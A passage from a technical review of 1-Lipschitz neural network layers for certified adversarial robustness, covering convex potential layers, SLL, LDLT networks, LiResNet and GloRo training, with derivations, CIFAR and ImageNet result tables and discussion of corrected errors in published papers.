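where φ is a convex function of a single number and each w_i is a vector of weights. A convex function of a linear expression is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions, so f is convex for any weights. This is a simple case of an input convex neural network, a network whose output is always a convex function of its input.

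Let σ be the derivative of φ. By the chain rule, the gradient of each term is w_i σ(w_i·x + b_i). If the vectors w_i are the rows of a matrix W, the whole gradient is

∇f(x) = Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

A function is convex exactly when its slope never decreases, so any non-decreasing activation σ can serve as the slope of a convex φ. The network never has to compute φ. For ReLU, φ(u) is u²/2 when u is positive and 0 otherwise.

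If σ is 1-Lipschitz, the product bound limits L to ‖W‖², because W and Wᵀ both have the spectral norm ‖W‖. Taking the longest step that this allows gives the convex potential layer:

z = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid qualify as σ. MinMax does not, because it compares activations with each other instead of applying one function to each.

With ReLU, multiplying W and b by 10 leaves the layer unchanged, since the factor of 100 in the branch cancels the factor of 100 in ‖W‖². To pass its input on unchanged, the layer needs biases negative enough to keep every ReLU at zero. Shrinking the weights towards zero, which works in an ordinary residual block, doesn't work here because the step size grows as the weights shrink.

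### What the layer does to distances

In one dimension, with ReLU, zero bias and a positive weight w, the weight cancels and the layer becomes

z = x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|.

In one dimension, a convex potential layer with a positive weight and zero bias computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. Its slope is 1 for negative inputs and −1 for positive ones, so it preserves the distance between any two inputs of the same sign. A negative weight gives |x| instead. The earlier example wrote |x| as a sum of two ReLUs, which gave a product bound of 2. The convex potential layer computes the same function with one ReLU and a bound of 1.

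The ordinary rule would give this block a constant of 3, because the branch has a constant of 2. The rule doesn't account for the minus sign or for the same W appearing on both sides of the ReLU. Together, these two properties ensure that the branch never pushes two points further apart in the direction of their difference. With a plus sign, the block could be x + 2 ReLU(x), which has a slope of 3 for positive inputs. For 12 convex potential layers, the ordinary rule would give a product bound of 3^12, or 531,441, instead of 1.

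In higher dimensions, a layer whose W has a single row folds the space along a plane. It reflects every point on one side to the other and leaves the remaining points where they are. Meunier and colleagues note that, with zero bias, this layer is the Householder activation, which other researchers had proposed for orthogonal networks. If W has several perpendicular rows of equal length, the layer makes several folds at once.

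Other weight matrices shrink some directions. Where all the ReLUs are active, the layer multiplies a direction with singular value s by 1 − 2(s/‖W‖)². The table compares this with a plain linear layer whose weights are divided by their spectral norm:

| Singular value, as a share of the largest | Length kept by the plain layer | Length kept by the convex potential layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% (reversed) |
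| 0.9 | 90% | 62% (reversed) |
| 0.7 | 70% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 98% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

The plain layer nearly erases directions with small singular values, but the convex potential layer's skip connection carries them through almost unchanged. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the convex potential layer as the "residual version" of spectral normalization. The layer can still lose signal, most in directions whose singular value is about 0.7 times the largest.

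### Computing the layer

The only expensive quantity is the spectral norm. The algorithm estimates it by power iteration, using a stored vector u:

1. Compute Wu and scale it to length 1. Call the result v.
2. Compute Wᵀv, scale it to length 1 and store it as the new u.
3. Estimate ‖W‖ as v·Wu, and set the step to 2 divided by the square of this estimate.

Training uses one power iteration per layer at each step. This is enough because the weights change only slightly between steps, so the stored vector remains a good starting point. A typical training run has about 200,000 steps, and therefore as many iterations per layer, whereas 100 are usually enough for convergence on fixed weights. For testing, Meunier and colleagues run 100 iterations per layer, which they need to do only once because the spectral norm does not depend on the image.

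If this estimate of the norm is 1% too low, the step is about 2% too long, and the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by about 4%. An upper bound on the norm would prevent this, but Meunier and colleagues decided against one because a loose bound would make the layer contract too much. For example, a bound of twice the true norm would make the step a quarter as long. The layer could then no longer fold space, and where the ReLUs are active, it would halve differences along the direction with the largest singular value.

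For images, W is a convolution. Its transpose is also a convolution, and the *Technical Appendix of 1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) explains how to construct it by swapping the kernel's input and output channels and flipping the kernel in both spatial directions. Each layer therefore performs two convolutions with one set of weights, and power iteration can use the same two convolutions.

The skip connection requires the output to have the same size as the input, so changes of size happen between layers. To add channels, the network appends channels of zeros, which the following layers can fill. The smallest CIFAR network, for example, appends 42 to the 3 colour channels of an image, giving 45. Appending zeros leaves all distances unchanged. To reduce the size, the network discards some of the numbers. For instance, the class scores can be the first 10 outputs of a much wider final layer.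 Discarding numbers can shrink distances but never increase them, so the bound stays at 1.

### Results on CIFAR

Meunier and colleagues trained networks of four sizes, from CPL-S to CPL-XL, which has 120 convolutional layers and 15 dense ones. For comparison, they retrained Trockman and Kolter's Cayley network and Singla and Feizi's skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC). They also quote published results for SOC+, an improved version with Householder activations and other additions. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

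| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-S | 75.6% | 62.3% | 46.9% | 32.2% | 22 |
| CPL-XL | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% | 163 |
| Cayley | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% | 31 |
| SOC, 20 layers | 78.0% | 62.7% | 46.0% | 30.3% | 52 |
| SOC+, 20 layers | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% | Not given |

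An epoch is one pass through the training images. CPL-XL has the highest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy at the smallest radius, while SOC+ is better at the two larger radii.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer, because the architectures differ. CPL-XL has 236 million parameters, compared with 27 million for the SOC network and 21 million for the Cayley network, and each epoch takes about three times as long as with SOC. CPL-S is more practical. Its certified accuracy at 36/255 is only 0.4 points below SOC's, and its epochs take less than half as long.

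On CIFAR-100, SOC did better:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-S | 44.0% | 29.9% | 19.1% | 11.0% |
| CPL-XL | 47.8% | 33.4% | 20.9% | 12.6% |
| Cayley | 43.3% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| SOC, 20 layers | 48.3% | 34.4% | 22.7% | 14.2% |
| SOC+, 20 layers | 47.8% | 34.8% | 23.7% | 15.8% |

The results also depend on the margin parameter in the training loss, which Meunier and colleagues set to 0.7. Larger values lowered clean accuracy but preserved more certified accuracy at large radii.

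### Accuracy under attack

The convex potential networks did much better against attacks than one would expect from their certificates. Meunier and colleagues attacked all the networks with 10 gradient steps per image. On CIFAR-10, CPL-S beat a 10-layer SOC network by more than 10 points of accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.8, though their certified accuracies at 36/255 were almost equal (62.3% and 62.0%). On CIFAR-100, the lead under attack was also about 10 points, at a radius of 0.6.

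A wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can mean that the certificate is too pessimistic or that the attack is too weak. Meunier and colleagues suggest that the certificate is too pessimistic for convex potential layers. Unlike orthogonal layers, these layers can shrink distances, so the network's true Lipschitz constant may be less than 1, the value used in the certificate.

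Ten gradient steps are a fairly weak test, but later results with a closely related layer make it less likely that a weak attack explains the whole gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Araujo and colleagues tested their SLL networks, which generalize the convex potential layer, with AutoAttack. One of the attacks in AutoAttack does not use gradients, so misleading gradients alone would not defeat it. On CIFAR-10, their largest network kept an accuracy of 70.3% under attack at a radius of 36/255 and 39.4% at a radius of 1, compared with certified accuracies of 65.8% and 27.3%. They later corrected an error in their code, and the corrected networks had certified accuracies of 64.8% and 20.6%, which also leave a wide gap.

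In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues write that convex potential layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training, which would mean that each layer shrinks the difference between two inputs only slightly. Even small losses can compound in a deep network. If each of the 135 layers in CPL-XL shrank a difference by 1%, only about a quarter of it would remain at the end, and the true safe radius would be about four times the certified one.

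The attacks also only show that the scores change slowly around the test images. The Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, so it could still be 1 even if the certificates understate robustness for nearly every real image.

### Training with a fixed step

To see what the constraint costs, Meunier and colleagues replaced 2/‖W‖² with a fixed step h, so that nothing prevented the weights from growing too large for it. The CIFAR-10 results were:

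| Fixed step h | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 85.10% | 61.45% |
| 0.1 | 82.23% | 62.99% |
| 0.01 | 78.53% | 60.98% |

With the longest step, clean accuracy was 6.6 points higher than CPL-XL's, but robustness was lower. Even the best accuracy under attack, 62.99%, was below the 64.4% that CPL-XL certifies against every possible attack at the same radius.

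The Lipschitz constants of these networks were unknown, so Meunier and colleagues did not certify them. The reasoning behind the step rule does bound each layer's Lipschitz constant by the larger of 1 and h‖W‖² − 1. Whether the product of these bounds would be small enough to certify anything depends on how large the trained weights are.

### How the layer has fared since

Prach and colleagues compared seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer in the same architecture, giving each the same training time instead of the same number of epochs. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours of training, using the best network size for each of four layers. Imagenette is a set of 10 easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

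| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | Not reported |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

SOC was slightly ahead on both CIFAR datasets and LOT led on Tiny-ImageNet, but the convex potential layer was clearly best on Imagenette, which has the largest images. A radius of 36/255 is very small for images of that size. Prach and colleagues favoured the convex potential layer overall after also considering speed and memory. In two hours, a medium-sized CIFAR network could complete 522 epochs with this layer, compared with 201 with SOC, 70 with Cayley and 11 with LOT.

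They also found that layers with a built-in skip connection generally performed better than those without one, and saw no sign that layers which can contract distances suffer from vanishing gradients. The main practical problem was that the convex potential layer is sensitive to its initial weights. Some training runs of the small network on CIFAR-100 failed with numerical errors.

The convex potential layer is already nonlinear, but Prach and colleagues got better results by alternating it with MinMax. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert (2023) replaced MinMax with a zigzag function whose slope changes from 1 to −1 and back at two learned points. With convex potential layers, this raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 62.2% to 63.0% on CIFAR-10, but the gains were only 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

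In another experiment, the zigzag function started as the identity, so it initially added no nonlinearity. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 63.0% with convex potential layers but fell from 60.7% to 51.2% with a linear layer called AOL. The likely reason is that the convex potential layer has its own nonlinearity from the start.

Newer designs have higher certified accuracy than the original networks. Araujo and colleagues' largest SLL network has about the same certified accuracy as CPL-XL at 36/255 (64.8% against 64.4%) but a much higher one at 108/255 (47.1% against 33.0%). Part of that difference may come from training, since Araujo and colleagues used a different loss and 1,000 epochs instead of 200. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters, about a quarter as many as CPL-XL, has a certified accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255.

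Other models still use the gradient step as a component. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses it in place of the usual MLP in a transformer. The step length is learned, so a block can take a shorter step than a convex potential layer's fixed step of 2/‖W‖².

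## Residual blocks derived from matrix inequalities

A convex potential layer divides its whole branch by a single number, ‖W‖², so one strong hidden unit weakens all the others. Araujo and colleagues give each hidden unit its own divisor. Their SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) computes

h(x) = x − 2 W T⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries t₁, t₂, … on its diagonal. Each hidden unit is now a column of W, because W here corresponds to Wᵀ in the previous section.

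Semidefinite programming (SDP) is optimization whose constraints are inequalities between matrices. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if u·Mu ≥ 0 for every vector u. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite.

The condition comes from control theory. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues used a similar one in LipSDP, a method that bounds the Lipschitz constant of a trained network by searching numerically for a suitable T. The search is too slow for large networks, so Araujo and colleagues look for formulas that always give a valid T.

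### Why the block is 1-Lipschitz

Let d be the difference between two inputs, v = Wᵀd the difference between the inputs to the hidden units, and s the difference between the units' outputs. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid have slopes between 0 and 1, so each sᵢ lies between 0 and vᵢ, which gives sᵢ² ≤ sᵢvᵢ.

The squared distance between the two outputs is

‖d − 2WT⁻¹s‖² = ‖d‖² − 4 Σ sᵢvᵢ/tᵢ + 4 ‖WT⁻¹s‖².

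The condition on T limits the last term. With u = T⁻¹s, it gives ‖Wu‖² ≤ u·Tu = Σ sᵢ²/tᵢ. Therefore

‖d − 2WT⁻¹s‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 4 Σ sᵢ(vᵢ − sᵢ)/tᵢ ≤ ‖d‖².

With ReLU, the condition cannot be weakened if the layer must be 1-Lipschitz for every bias. A large enough bias makes all the hidden units active near a given input, where the block then has the Jacobian I − 2WT⁻¹Wᵀ. If T − WᵀW is not positive semidefinite, this matrix has an eigenvalue below −1, so the block increases the distance between some nearby inputs.

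The same T also makes the plain linear layer WT^(−1/2)x + b 1-Lipschitz. Each choice of T therefore gives a pair of layers, one linear and one residual:

| Choice of T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖² times the identity | Spectral normalization | Convex potential layer |
| The identity, with WᵀW = I | Orthogonal layer | x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b) |
| Row sums of \|WᵀW\| | Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | SLL with equal weights |

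### Row sums in place of the spectral norm

The entry mᵢⱼ of WᵀW is the dot product of columns i and j of W. SLL sets

tᵢ = Σⱼ |mᵢⱼ| qⱼ/qᵢ,

where training learns a positive weight qᵢ for each hidden unit. Araujo and colleagues show that this T is valid with Gershgorin's circle theorem, but there is also a direct argument. For any u, the value of u·WᵀWu is at most the sum of |mᵢⱼ||uᵢ||uⱼ| over all pairs, and

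2|uᵢ||uⱼ| ≤ uᵢ² qⱼ/qᵢ + uⱼ² qᵢ/qⱼ.

Substituting this into the sum gives exactly Σ tᵢuᵢ², or u·Tu.

The formula needs no power iteration, so it cannot underestimate a spectral norm. It also takes little compute. An epoch of the largest SLL network took 105 seconds, compared with 163 seconds for a convex potential network of the same size.

Suppose W has two columns, (4, 1) and (0, 1). Then

WᵀW = [ 17 1 ; 1 1 ],

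whose largest eigenvalue is about 17.06. When only one hidden unit is active, the block multiplies differences along that unit's column by 1 − 2mᵢᵢ/tᵢ. A factor of −1 is a complete fold, and a factor of 1 means that the unit does nothing.

| Choice of T | t₁ and t₂ | Factor for unit 1 | Factor for unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 17.06 and 17.06 | −0.99 | 0.88 |
| Row sums, q = (1, 1) | 18 and 2 | −0.89 | 0 |
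| Row sums, q = (1, 4) | 21 and 1.25 | −0.62 | −0.60 |

With the spectral norm, the smaller unit has almost no effect. Row sums make it much more active and the larger unit slightly less active. However, equal weights erase differences along the second column, so learning q helps. Setting q to about (1, 0.062) recovers the spectral-norm choice.

With more than two units, the largest row sum can exceed the squared spectral norm for every q. For example, a matrix whose three columns have length 1 and lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, has a squared spectral norm of 1.5. Equal weights make every tᵢ equal to 2, and no other weights bring all three below 2. The formula uses only the absolute values of the dot products, so it doesn't account for the partial cancellation between these columns. If all three units are active, the convex potential layer preserves lengths, while SLL with equal weights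 halves them. SLL with row sums is therefore not a strict generalization of the convex potential layer, although the condition on T covers both.

A numerical solver could find a better T, but Araujo and colleagues consider this impractical beyond toy problems.

### The results and their correction

Araujo and colleagues used the architectures from the convex potential paper, from a small network with 41 million parameters to an extra-large one with 236 million. The coding error mentioned earlier had raised the extra-large network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 64.8% to 65.8%.

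The original code computed the ratio in T as qⱼ/(qᵢ + 0.000001) to avoid dividing by zero. The added constant makes every tᵢ too small and the layer's step too long. The error is negligible when q is near 1 but not when q is tiny. With a single hidden unit and q = 0.000001, the code halves T, and the slope on the active side becomes 1 − 4 = −3 instead of −1. A layer that stretches distances can produce larger margins, so training may push q towards small values.

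Kai Hu and coauthors found the error, and Araujo and colleagues added an erratum in October 2023. The corrected code replaces q with its exponential, which is always positive. As a check, they trained networks with the faulty formula and certified them with the correct one, which gave 64.6%. Later tables differ because some quote the original figure, which also remains in the main tables of the corrected paper.

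The SLL rows below show the corrected results:

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CPL-XL | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% | Not given |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL Small | 71.5% | 62.8% | 53.7% | 45.2% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL X-Large | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 20.6% |
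| CIFAR-100 | CPL-XL | 47.8% | 33.4% | 20.9% | 12.6% | Not given |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL Large | 43.7% | 33.7% | 26.3% | 20.7% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL Small | 45.8% | 34.8% | 26.5% | 20.2% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL X-Large | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% | 8.3% |

The correction changes the comparison with AOL, a linear layer without a skip connection. The original SLL figures were higher than AOL's at every radius on both datasets. After the correction, SLL is still ahead on CIFAR-100, but AOL is ahead on CIFAR-10 at all but the smallest radius, with 136 million parameters to SLL's 236 million.

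The correction also removes most of the apparent benefit of network size at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1, the extra-large network's certified accuracy exceeded the small network's by 6.9 points in the original results and by 1.2 points in the corrected ones. The small network's figures barely changed, as one would expect if the error compounded over many layers.

As with the convex potential layer, certified accuracy at large radii also depends heavily on the margin used in the loss. With the original code, raising the margin from the smallest to the largest of three values increased the extra-large network's certified accuracy at radius 1 from 16.3% to 29.6%, but reduced its clean accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6%.

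On Tiny-ImageNet, the original paper reports 32.1% clean accuracy and 23.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 for the extra-large SLL network. A method that computes a separate Lipschitz bound around each image reached 36.9% and 23.4%. At 72/255, SLL had the higher certified accuracy, 16.8% against 12.7%, and it processed the validation set in 8 seconds instead of 41 minutes. The erratum does not recompute the certified accuracies for Tiny-ImageNet, so they are not reliable.

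### Does the network's size explain the result?

Hu and colleagues suspected that SLL's accuracy came mainly from its 236 million parameters, many of them in wide dense layers. They put SLL blocks into their own architecture, which has 12 blocks with 512 channels each, and it certified 59.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 30.2% of CIFAR-100 images at 36/255. With their linear residual blocks instead, the same architecture certified 66.9% and 38.3%, using 49 million parameters.

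This is good evidence that SLL was the weaker block in that architecture. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the corrected small SLL network reaches certified accuracies of 62.8% and 34.8% with 41 million parameters. Increasing the parameter count to 236 million adds about two points on each dataset, less than the small network's lead over the transplanted version.

The arrangement of the layers probably matters too. The small SLL network has 20 convolutional layers and 7 dense ones, while Hu and colleagues' design has 12 blocks between a few fixed layers. They had also developed their architecture and training method for a different block.

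### Why the branch has one hidden layer

Unlike an ordinary residual branch, SLL has only one hidden layer and uses the same matrix on both sides of it. A more general condition in Araujo and colleagues' paper shows where this restriction comes from. It covers blocks of the form

h(x) = Hx + G σ(Wᵀx + b),

where H acts on the skip connection and G is a separate output matrix. The block is 1-Lipschitz if some diagonal matrix Λ with non-negative entries makes

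[ I − HᵀH   −HᵀG − WΛ ; −GᵀH − ΛWᵀ   2Λ − GᵀG ]

positive semidefinite.

An ordinary skip connection has H = I, which makes the top-left block zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero block on its diagonal also has zeros in the rest of those rows, so G must equal −WΛ. Setting T = 2Λ⁻¹ then gives SLL.

This limitation follows from the 1-Lipschitz requirement itself, not just from the method. Suppose that one ReLU is active, with input weights w and output weights g, so that the block maps a difference d between two inputs to d + (w·d)g. If g has a component perpendicular to w, the block stretches a difference that points mostly along that component and slightly along w. Each unit's output weights must therefore be parallel to its input weights.

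Every SLL block is a gradient step on a convex potential that gives each hidden unit its own weight. The block's Jacobian is symmetric, so a single block can reflect or shrink differences between inputs but cannot rotate them by 90 degrees. Two blocks together can produce this rotation by composing two reflections. The approximation result from *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* applies to branches with one hidden layer, so the main drawback of shallow branches may be that a network needs more blocks.

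The input and output of an SLL block must have the same size, as in the convex potential layer. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024), which uses SLL to model the distance from a point to a surface, also pads its inputs with zeros. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, places convolutions before and after the SLL block to change the number of channels or reduce the image size.

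Without the skip connection (H = 0), the condition is much less restrictive and allows two different matrices. Wang and Manchester's sandwich layers (2023) are solutions of this kind, with a weight matrix on each side of the activation and a joint constraint on the two. For the earlier example |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the product bound is 2, while the joint condition with Λ = I gives a bound of 1, which is the true constant.

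### Extending the conditions to MinMax

Like the convex potential layer, SLL cannot use MinMax. For example, the block x − 2 MinMax(x) triples the difference between two inputs that differ by (1, −1) if MinMax swaps the coordinates of both.

One can rewrite MinMax with ReLUs and a linear skip connection, but the usual condition then bounds its Lipschitz constant by √2 instead of 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions for GroupSort, which sorts the entries within groups of any size and is the same as MinMax when the groups are pairs. The derivation uses the facts that sorting never increases the distance between two vectors and that it preserves the sum of each group.

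One method bounds the Lipschitz constant of residual networks whose blocks have the form x + G·GroupSort(Wx + b). It places all the blocks in one matrix inequality, so it can account for how they interact instead of multiplying their separate bounds. It only bounds the constant of an existing network and does not provide a layer to train.

The main experiments use small plain networks trained on images of handwritten digits:

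| MinMax network | Largest slope found by sampling | New bound | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units each | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.5 |
| 8 layers, 32 units each | 113 | 401 | 780 |
| 18 layers, 32 units each | 267 | 17,432 | 73,405 |

The new bound is always smaller than the product bound, but with 18 layers it is still 65 times the largest sampled slope. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so the true Lipschitz constant may be closer to the bound than this ratio suggests. Pauli and colleagues also list scaling to large networks as a limitation.

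### Deeper branches

If the branch has two or more hidden layers, the corresponding matrix inequality cannot certify an unweighted skip connection as 1-Lipschitz. The top-left block is again zero, and the first layer's weights now appear alone beside it, so they would have to be zero. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, therefore use a learned matrix A on the skip connection:

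x_new = A x + B wₙ,

where w₁ = σ(C₁x + b₁) and each later hidden layer is wⱼ = σ(Cⱼwⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ).

They collect the conditions for all the layers in one large matrix and factor it as LDLᵀ. Here L is a lower triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal, and D is zero except for a series of square blocks along its diagonal. The large matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when every block of D is. This turns one complicated condition into a sequence of simpler ones:

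1. The first block of D is I − AᵀA when the target constant is 1, so A must have a spectral norm of at most 1.
2. Each following block limits the next matrix Cⱼ, given the matrices before it.
3. The last block limits B.

To satisfy these limits for any trainable matrix V, they use V(αI + VᵀV)^(−1/2), with α positive. This replaces each singular value s of V with s/√(α + s²), which is always below 1. They then rescale the result to the size each condition allows.

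However, the published formulas do not guarantee a 1-Lipschitz residual block. The last block of D should contain the square of a sum, but the paper adds the squares of the two terms and omits their cross terms. In one dimension with one hidden layer, the correct condition is

2 − B² − (AB + C)²/(1 − A²) ≥ 0,

while the published one has A²B² + C² in place of (AB + C)². With A = 0.5, B = 0.82 and C = 0.87, the left-hand side is about 0.09 in the published version and −0.86 in the correct one. The published version therefore allows the block 0.5x + 0.82 ReLU(0.87x), whose slope is about 1.21 for positive inputs. With two hidden layers, the formulas allow 0.5x + 0.77 ReLU(ReLU(0.86x)), whose slope is about 1.16.

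The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so doubling the affected terms would restore the guarantee, but it would force the weights to be smaller.

Juston and colleagues tested the design on 121 classification datasets from the UCI repository, mostly small tables of measurements with between 3 and 262 features. Every network has four hidden layers. They summarize the results as accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL, which are probably relative gains, since the paired differences are small in percentage points. The median difference in certified accuracy was 1.2 points at a radius of 36/255 and between 1.7 and 1.9 points at the larger radii. The median difference in clean accuracy was 0.2 points and not statistically significant.

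The missing terms leave the certified figures for the residual version unproven. Some of its lead over SLL could come from blocks that stretch distances, as in the original SLL code. The error does not affect the version without a skip connection, where A = 0 and the cross terms vanish. That version had the highest mean clean accuracy, 72.2%, but a lower certified accuracy than SLL.

Sandwich layers certified the most points at every radius. Their average rank among the six methods at 36/255 was 2.0, compared with 2.7 for the residual LDLT network and 3.4 for both SLL and orthogonal layers. The widest sandwich networks had about 40% more parameters than the widest SLL networks, so the comparison is not at equal size. Still, the results show no sign that a skip connection helps at this depth.

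The computation required by the LDLT construction grows with the cube of the layer width, because each matrix needs an inverse square root. Juston and colleagues replace the square root with a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix that serves the same purpose with about an eighth of the computation. They report that deep residual versions are still numerically unstable without more robust Cholesky routines. Convolutions would also require complex-number arithmetic and larger matrices. They considered training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet too computationally demanding, so the design has no results on the standard image benchmarks.

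## LiResNet: a linear branch whose constant can be computed

LiResNet (Linear ResNet), introduced by Hu and colleagues in 2023, removes the nonlinearity from the residual branch. Convex potential layers and SLL keep a residual block 1-Lipschitz by tying the branch's output weights to its input weights. LiResNet leaves the weights free, because the Lipschitz constant of a linear block is easy to compute and training can keep it small. It was the first network to provide fast deterministic robustness certificates on ImageNet.

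### The linear residual block

A LiResNet block computes

y = x + Conv(x),

where Conv is a single convolution. A MinMax activation follows the sum, whereas an ordinary residual block has an activation inside the branch, between its convolutions.

If W is the matrix of the convolution, the sum multiplies its input by I + W, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly ‖I + W‖. MinMax does not increase this constant.

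The identity I is a convolution whose kernel has a 1 at the centre for each channel's connection to itself and 0 everywhere else. Adding this kernel to the branch's kernel turns the whole block into one convolution, so power iteration can estimate the block's spectral norm.

Suppose a block acts on a one-dimensional signal with one channel, and its branch has the kernel (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). The branch scales signals by at most 0.4, which happens when their signs alternate, so the usual rule gives the block a constant of 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. But adding the input to the branch's output gives the whole block the kernel (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which replaces each value with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. The block's true constant is therefore 1.

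A small matrix shows how much the direction of the branch output can matter. Let

W = [ −0.2 0.6 ; −0.6 −0.2 ], so that I + W = [ 0.8 0.6 ; −0.6 0.8 ].

The spectral norm of W is √0.4, or about 0.63, so the usual bound, 1 + ‖W‖, is about 1.63. But I + W is a rotation by about 37 degrees, so its spectral norm is 1. For 12 such blocks, multiplying the values of ‖I + W‖ gives a bound of 1. Multiplying the usual bounds gives about 358, which would make every certified radius about 358 times smaller.

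This branch meets the exact condition for a 1-Lipschitz block with equality, because its inward component offsets the lengthening caused by its sideways component. Neither a single SLL block nor an averaged block can compute this rotation.

The block's constant can also exceed 1. If W were 0.63 times the identity, ‖I + W‖ would be 1.63, the same as the usual bound. Computing the constant exactly removes the error at the skip connection, but training has to keep it small. The product of the blocks' constants can still overestimate the constant of the whole network.

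### The whole network

LiResNet has four parts, which Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) describe in a follow-up paper, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*:

- The stem is a single convolution that turns the image into a set of feature maps.
- The backbone is a stack of linear residual blocks, for example 12 blocks with 512 channels each.
- The neck has one or two layers that turn the feature maps into a single vector.
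- The head computes the class scores from that vector.

Certified networks rarely use batch normalization because it tends to loosen the Lipschitz bound. LiResNet instead multiplies each branch by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks.

For example, if every branch is a 90-degree rotation, 12 blocks stretch distances by a factor of 64 without the scaling and about 1.6 with it. Training can undo the scaling by enlarging the weights, so the scaling mainly affects how training starts rather than what the blocks can compute.

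### GloRo: training with an option to abstain

The convex potential layer fixes its Lipschitz bound at 1 for any weights. LiResNet has no such limit and relies on GloRo training, a method from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021). GloRo gives the classifier one extra output, which stands for abstaining. Let j be the class with the highest score, ε the radius to certify, and K_ij an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference f_j − f_i. The score of the extra output is

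f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of (f_i(x) + ε K_ij).

A perturbation of length ε can reduce the margin of class j over class i by at most ε K_ij. If f_j is higher than f_⊥, no such perturbation can raise another class above j, so the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network abstains.

The simplest version of GloRo sets K_ij to the sum of the bounds for the two scores. Bounding the difference between the scores directly is tighter. When the last layer is linear, this tighter bound is the product bound for the earlier layers times ‖w_j − w_i‖, as in the sharper certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues.

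Abstaining is never the correct answer during training, so an ordinary classification loss penalizes a high f_⊥. Training can reduce this penalty by increasing the margins or reducing K_ij. The Lipschitz constant does not need to be 1, because rescaling all the scores leaves the certified radius unchanged.

Leino and colleagues found that training can make the product bound much tighter. On CIFAR-10, the bound was about 12 million for an ordinary network and 15.8 for a GloRo network. A search for the GloRo network's steepest slope found 11.0, so its bound was at most about 1.4 times the true constant. On Tiny-ImageNet, the GloRo network's bound was 12.5, and the search found a slope of 5.9.

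Leino and colleagues prove that if a network can certify a finite set of points with a separate Lipschitz bound around each one, another network can certify the same points with one global bound. Using a single constant for all inputs therefore need not limit certification, even though it may be too pessimistic for a network that is steep only in places that no image comes near.

For two classes, the proof constructs a function whose value grows in proportion to the distance from a boundary between the two sets of points. Certified points of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so a boundary can lie more than ε from every point. The function is equally steep everywhere, so its global and local Lipschitz constants are equal. The theorem does not show that training will find such a function. In the CIFAR-10 network, the steepest slopes found near individual images averaged 3.7, well below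 the global bound of 15.8.

GloRo estimates every layer's spectral norm by power iteration, as convex potential layers do. It runs the iteration with little compute during training, then to convergence for the final certificate.

### EMMA: pushing away all the rivals

The abstaining score depends on only one rival, the class that is closest to overtaking the prediction. With 1,000 classes, many others may be almost as close. Pushing one of them down can simply leave another in its place. Hu and colleagues therefore introduced a loss called Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), which raises the score of every rival at once. If y is the correct class, the loss is

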